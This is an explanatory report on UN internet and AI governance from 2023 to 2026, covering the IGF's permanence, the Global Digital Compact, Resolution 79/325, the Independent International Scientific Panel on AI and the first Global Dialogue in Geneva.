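In a 2023 policy brief on the future Global Digital Compact, Guterres suggested that states might ask him to convene another yearly meeting, a Digital Cooperation Forum, to follow up on their commitments. The forum would be the centre of a "hub-and-spoke arrangement" with existing organisations. The IGF, ICANN and the IETF would continue to handle internet governance. The forum would connect their work with that of other bodies and look for gaps, including in the governance of AI, but it would not negotiate agreements.

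This was closer to the digital commons architecture, in which separate tracks report to a common yearly meeting, than to IGF Plus. It would also have given another body several of the tasks planned for the IGF, including reducing duplication between organisations, which was meant for the Cooperation Accelerator, and promoting solutions to policy gaps, which was meant for the Policy Incubator. Guterres had reason to want a broader forum, since the Compact would cover data, human rights and AI as well as the internet. But he had backed a stronger IGF only three years earlier, and its supporters could reasonably ask why it should now become one of many bodies linked to a new forum.

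The technical community objected above all to Guterres's description of the new forum as "tripartite". At a European meeting in June 2023, Gill explained that the three parties were governments, the private sector and civil society, with the technical community included in the last. Costerton, Wilson and Curran (2023), who led ICANN and the regional address registries for the Asia-Pacific and North America, called this an attempt to minimise the technical community's role in *The Global Digital Compact*. They argued that their organisations' daily work of keeping the internet running was quite different from the work of campaigners and charities, and that the WSIS agreements had recognised the difference.

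The WSIS agreements only partly support them. The UN's ten-year review of WSIS in 2015 listed the technical community separately from civil society. But the 2005 Tunis Agenda recognised the technical community "within those stakeholder groups" it had already named, such as business and civil society, and its definition of internet governance mentions only governments, the private sector and civil society. Costerton and colleagues quoted the first of these passages but wrote that the founding documents contained no tripartite structure.

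Their argument from function is stronger, at least for the internet, because address registries and standards bodies are mostly non-profit organisations that look after something everyone shares. AI has no close equivalent. Many of the engineers who know most about advanced models work for the companies that sell them, so a separate seat for the technical community could give those companies a second voice. If the seat went to university researchers instead, it would overlap with the one academics usually have.

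The UN responded in the first draft of the Compact, which left out the Digital Cooperation Forum, recognised the technical community as a separate group and supported the IGF, according to ICANN's *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024). In May 2024, the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism's *Statement to the GDC Rev1 Meeting* (2024) welcomed the next draft because it relied more on the WSIS arrangements and reduced the duplication of forums. By June 2025 Gill himself was warning against new forums, because the UN was short of money.

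### The December 2025 review

The IGF's future remained uncertain until the end of 2025. Its mandate had always been temporary, and the UN had renewed it in 2010 and 2015, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. The next renewal was due at the twenty-year review of WSIS.

On 17 December 2025 the General Assembly made the IGF "a permanent forum of the United Nations" in its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). States adopted the document by consensus, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs continues to host the secretariat, with "appropriate staffing and resources" under the UN's budget procedures. This goes further than the plans for IGF Plus, since the two governments had ruled out direct UN funding in 2020. But the General Assembly did not set a budget. It asked the Secretary-General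 to propose, before its session ends in September 2026, a way to fund the forum sustainably.

Making the IGF permanent could have drawbacks. At the forum's June 2025 meeting, Bertrand de la Chapelle of the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network, which works on legal conflicts over the internet, warned that the IGF would lose its value if it came further under normal UN procedures. He saw it as a "sandbox" for trying out new ways of working. Member states control the UN's budget, so relying on it could give them more influence over the IGF. They also asked the forum to set up a dialogue among governments, though with all other groups taking part. But an organisation that must keep raising donations and renewing its mandate also has reasons to be cautious. The technical community evidently thought permanence was worth the risk. Its coalition welcomed the result the next day, according to CADE's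 *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance*.

The General Assembly gave the IGF no special role in governing AI. The forum may discuss "emerging technologies", and UN bodies should take its results into account. But the General Assembly asked UN agencies to survey their AI training programmes, find the gaps and report to the Global Dialogue, the separate meeting on AI that states had created under the Compact. In 2019, William Drake had advised that the IGF should keep to the internet and leave AI to a new body, and that is largely what happened.

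### The units of IGF Plus, one by one

The **Advisory Group** exists only in a weaker form. The High-level Panel wanted one group to replace the MAG, but the IGF now has both the MAG and a Leadership Panel. The Leadership Panel's prominent members have more access to ministers and chief executives, but only the MAG controls the programme.

**The Cooperation Accelerator was never built.** The two governments recommended it in 2020, along with liaison officers at other organisations. Five years later the Leadership Panel was still proposing a regular liaison with technical organisations and a link to the group that coordinates UN agencies' work on digital issues. When the panel's members travel to other meetings, they do some of the work intended for the Accelerator, but nobody has the job of finding organisations that should be cooperating and bringing them together.

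The IGF has built a weaker form of the Policy Incubator. It kept its dynamic coalitions and best practice forums and added policy networks. All of these groups study particular subjects between meetings and can make recommendations, and the General Assembly has asked the IGF to report its results to other UN bodies. The procedure at the centre of the original plan is missing. If a finance ministry wanted an audit standard for AI in lending, it could raise the matter at the IGF, but no unit would have to examine its request, draft a proposal and take it to governments. *Beyond permanence*, a paper published by CircleID in 2026, still lists outputs and policy impact among the IGF's strategic challenges.

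**The Observatory and Help Desk were never built.** Participants in the consultation liked the idea but worried that it would duplicate existing work, so the two governments reduced it to a "database of databases" and a desk that would forward questions. The General Assembly's 2025 account of the IGF's activities does not include even this smaller version. The ITU and UNDP took on directing requests for training and advice, and in April 2021 they were still designing the network for this.

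## The Global Digital Compact and the UN's two AI bodies, 2023 to 2026

### The AI Advisory Body

Guterres convened the AI Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, more than three years after promising one in the Roadmap. He chose 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominees, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity, as the members of the High-level Panel had, although he had planned a body made up of states and organisations.

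In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they repeated the Roadmap's complaint about the absence of developing countries and put numbers to it. They looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. The members also counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards bodies by June 2024, but found no agreed definitions of terms such as fairness and safety. They made seven recommendations:

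- A scientific panel would report each year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks.
- A policy dialogue would bring governments and other stakeholders together twice a year.
- A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI systems, and look for gaps.
- A network of training centres would share expertise, computing power and data.
- A global fund would help countries that could not otherwise afford these things.
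- A data framework would set common principles for the data that developers use to train AI.
- A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support all the others.

The members took their precedents mostly from outside internet governance. The scientific panel would learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, and from the UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation. It would inform the dialogue much as the IPCC informs the UN climate conference. The members mentioned the IGF only as one of several meetings that could supplement the dialogue, along with the ITU's AI for Good summit. The standards exchange came closest to an internet model, since it resembled the map of norms that Chehadé and Abusitta had wanted for COGOV. But unlike the IETF, it would have registered and debated standards without writing them.

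The AI Advisory Body also thought AI might one day need monitoring, verification and enforcement, and pointed to the treaties that limit the spread of weapons. Its members discussed an international AI agency but did not recommend one, partly because large institutions are hard to create.

### What the Compact promised for the internet and for AI

The General Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the AI Advisory Body released its report. States had been negotiating the AI section since the spring. In April the civil society group Global Partners Digital agreed "in principle" that the UN had useful work to do on AI governance, in its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024). The final text included the scientific panel and the dialogue. It replaced the fund with a request to Guterres for voluntary funding options, and the standards exchange with a call for standards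 bodies to work together.

The Global Digital Compact covers the internet in paragraphs 26 to 29 and AI in paragraphs 50 to 63, and it gives stakeholders other than states a stronger position in the internet paragraphs. Paragraph 27 states that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature". It names the private sector, civil society and the technical and academic communities alongside governments, and reaffirms the WSIS agreements. Paragraph 28 recognises the IGF as the main multistakeholder platform for discussing internet governance.

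On AI, paragraph 50 calls for "full and equal representation of all countries" but only for the "meaningful participation" of stakeholders. In paragraph 56(a), states committed to establishing the Scientific Panel "within the United Nations", with regionally balanced membership. In paragraph 56(b), they promised the Global Dialogue, "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". Paragraph 57 left governments to negotiate the design of both bodies, in consultation with other stakeholders.

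This difference is partly historical. ICANN and the IETF were already running when governments first argued over them at WSIS, so states could recognise an arrangement they had not made, whereas AI had no such institutions. Governments did create the IGF, through the Tunis Agenda, yet other groups help to run it. An intergovernmental start therefore did not rule out a multistakeholder result for AI, but it left governments to decide how much influence to share.

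In July 2024 Vinton Cerf, World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee and other leading internet engineers objected to this way of working in an open letter to Guterres and Gill. They complained that governments were drafting the Compact among themselves, with little of the open, consensus-driven method that had built the internet. They also feared that some proposals would centralise governance of the internet, which is a decentralised network.

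By then the drafters had dropped the Digital Cooperation Forum and recognised the technical community as a separate group. They also strengthened the general principle on stakeholders. In the May draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), cooperation would "involve all stakeholders, according to their respective roles and responsibilities". In the final text, cooperation itself would be multistakeholder, but the phrase about respective roles remained. That phrase goes back to WSIS, where governments claimed policy as their own role. States did not address the engineers' complaint about procedure. They negotiated the text to the end and invited others to endorse it afterwards.

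The fear of centralisation applies less well to AI because a few companies already decide how the most advanced models work, and a UN meeting would be unlikely to centralise those decisions further.

### How Resolution 79/325 set up the two bodies

Governments spent the first eight months of 2025 negotiating how the two AI bodies would be set up and run. On 26 August, the UN General Assembly adopted the result without a vote as Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

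The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. The Secretary-General must consider candidates' expertise, the mix of disciplines, regions and genders, and any nominations from governments. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and must continue to do so once appointed.

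Each year the Scientific Panel's members publish a summary report of existing research, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They may also publish briefs on particular themes. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), from which negotiations began in February, also proposed that the Panel give early warnings about fast-moving technologies and that a selection committee oversee the choice of members, but neither proposal was adopted. The members can still use a brief to warn governments, but the resolution does not task them with looking out for new dangers.

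The resolution also excludes military AI. The June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applied this limit to the resolution itself. The July draft extended it to the activities of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Both bodies must therefore leave aside autonomous weapons, which the High-level Panel had most clearly opposed in 2019. The resolution does not specify how to treat a general-purpose model that both a hospital and an army can use.

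The Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, alongside an existing UN event. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each meeting, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards, which participants do not have to approve.

| | IGF | Global Dialogue | Scientific Panel | IPCC |
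|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone | Governments and registered stakeholders | 40 experts | Governments, and the scientists who write the reports |
| Who sets the agenda | The MAG, with members from all groups | Two co-chairs, both ambassadors so far | The experts, within their mandate | Governments |
| Regular output | Discussion and optional recommendations | A co-chairs' summary | A yearly report and shorter briefs | Assessment reports |
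| Do governments approve the text? | No | Not the summary | No | Yes, the summary for policymakers |

Like the IGF, the Global Dialogue is an open, yearly meeting that makes no binding decisions. But it has no equivalent of the MAG, so companies and civil society groups have no guaranteed say in the programme. It also has a task that the IGF never had, which is to hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The co-chairs of the second meeting must hold these consultations and take account of other stakeholders' contributions.

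In the July draft of this task, governments would have negotiated a declaration, which companies and other groups could then endorse. The final wording is less ambitious and drops the option to endorse, but it still takes the Global Dialogue further than the IGF, where governments never have to agree on a text.

Like the IPCC, the Scientific Panel assesses existing research, leaves policy to governments and reports to a political meeting. But it has no assembly of governments to approve its conclusions, an omission that was one of the most disputed points in the negotiations.

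### The Scientific Panel's appointment and first report

Guterres put forward his 40 nominees in early 2026. He had picked them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, according to the Inquirer. In February the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, told the General Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". She said authoritarian governments might influence such bodies, and criticised the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The objection about ceding authority does not apply to the Scientific Panel, which has no authority over anyone and may not even recommend a policy. The complaint about transparency has more merit. The UN published its criteria, but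 its own offices reviewed the candidates, and governments had dropped the selection committee that might have answered the complaint.

Developing countries wanted governments to be more involved. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 of them in the negotiations, described the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* in June 2026. The bloc asked for a larger part in nominations and a limited channel through which governments could give administrative guidance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The compromise gave weight to governments' nominations but kept governments out of the drafting.

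This makes the Scientific Panel much faster than its model, the IPCC, whose assessments take six or seven years. Governments also find it increasingly hard to agree on the IPCC's text as the politics of climate change grow more bitter. A report on AI that took that long would describe systems that developers had already replaced. But government approval also gives the IPCC some of its influence, because a government that has accepted a summary line by line cannot easily dismiss it later. No government has committed itself to the Scientific Panel's findings in that way.

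Oweke also worried about corporate influence. Four of the 40 members worked mainly for large American technology firms, and industry pays for much of the research that the members assess. Disclosing these interests does not remove them. But without company researchers, the Scientific Panel would lose knowledge of advanced models that few outsiders have, and four members cannot outvote the other 36. The four might still have disproportionate influence when the subject is their employers' unpublished work.

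Another problem is that the resolution did not specify who would write the Scientific Panel's rules of procedure. At the IPCC, governments write the rules in a plenary, including those on conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. Oweke attributed the resolution's vagueness to governments' failure to agree on anything more detailed. He also noted that the briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the yearly report, which matters because the briefs are the quickest way to respond to a new development.

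The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published their *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The report also says that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but may miss their chance if they wait until it is conclusive. It covers seven areas, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and child safety.

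The 40 members had only four months to assess a broad field, and they presented the report as a beginning. Governments then had just five days to read it before the Global Dialogue opened.

### The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

The meeting, held on 6 and 7 July, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three scholars of international law. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gave lower figures of over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, and also counted more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. Even the lower country count includes many of the 118 countries that had joined none of the AI Advisory Body's seven initiatives. Poor representation had been a complaint from WSIS through the Roadmap, and the Global Dialogue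 was much more representative than what came before.

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* welcomed their appointment as a shift away from the Western countries that usually dominate such meetings. The co-chairs grouped the discussions under four themes: the effects of AI on society, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and compatible systems of governance, and human rights and oversight.

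#### The part of civil society

On the first morning, governments had two hours of plenary time and other stakeholders had a separate hour, according to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Companies and civil society groups also had to register, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* warned them that deadlines and eligibility might vary by session. At the IGF, by contrast, all groups take part on the same terms.

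The organisers were open in other respects. The United Nations announced beforehand that senior people from outside government could apply to co-chair the thematic discussions. A director of the Association for Progressive Communications (2026), a civil society network, gave a keynote on the second day. After the meeting, the co-chairs answered questions from civil society groups, academics and companies, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

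Civil society groups could therefore speak, but their influence on the result is harder to find. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, the groups' joint account of the meeting, asked the co-chairs to include prohibitions in the summary, covering biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and systems that make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain. The military exclusion was bound to keep some of these out, but the Global Dialogue is free to discuss mass surveillance and social scoring, which have civilian uses.

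#### What the co-chairs found agreement on

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. They reported four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so they need investment and shared technology.
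- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

They include none of the prohibitions, nor the Scientific Panel's warning that safeguards are falling behind, although its members had presented the report on the first morning. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

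Joris de Mooij of New York University attributed this partly to the size of the meeting. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), he wrote that including every country gives the Global Dialogue its legitimacy but makes agreement on substance harder. Fewer countries negotiated the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which made agreement easier but gave the principles less legitimacy.

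#### Human rights

The third area of convergence is less secure than the summary suggests. The lawyers writing for EJIL: Talk! read the delegations' statements in Geneva and concluded that the need for a global approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions". The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Türkiye nor Japan referred to human rights.

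A country can leave human rights out of a short speech without opposing them. Japan left them out, which is a reason not to read too much into the other omissions. All these governments had accepted Resolution 79/325, which lists respect for human rights among the Global Dialogue's subjects. The statements are better evidence of governments' priorities than of opposition to human rights. For many developing countries, access to the technology was most urgent, and the lawyers thought this subject was the most likely to produce commitments. The lawyers found little in the statements about which forum should prevent AI from endangering peace and security.

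### The second Dialogue and the 2027 review

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Scientific Panel's next annual report will inform the meeting.

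Williams and Cha also have to run the consultations on common understandings, which will feed into the high-level review of the Compact in September 2027. De Mooij suggested that they use the Scientific Panel's work to guide the consultations and the structure of the meeting. This could bring the warning about safeguards back into the discussion. Civil society groups want the co-chairs to consult at the IGF as well, which would let more people give their views before governments settle the text.

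Resolution 79/325 does not define how governments are to "agree". If every state must consent, the United States could block any text that it thinks gives the UN a role in governing AI. If a majority is enough, governments could proceed as they did when they appointed the Scientific Panel, but the text would lack the support of the United States, where the companies with the strongest public models are based. The easiest text to agree on would cover training, computing power and the protection of children, and say little about advanced models.

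At the September review, the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue both bodies' terms of reference. By then, the Global Dialogue will have met only twice, and the Scientific Panel's first members will be about halfway through their three-year terms. The IGF, by contrast, has been permanent since December 2025.
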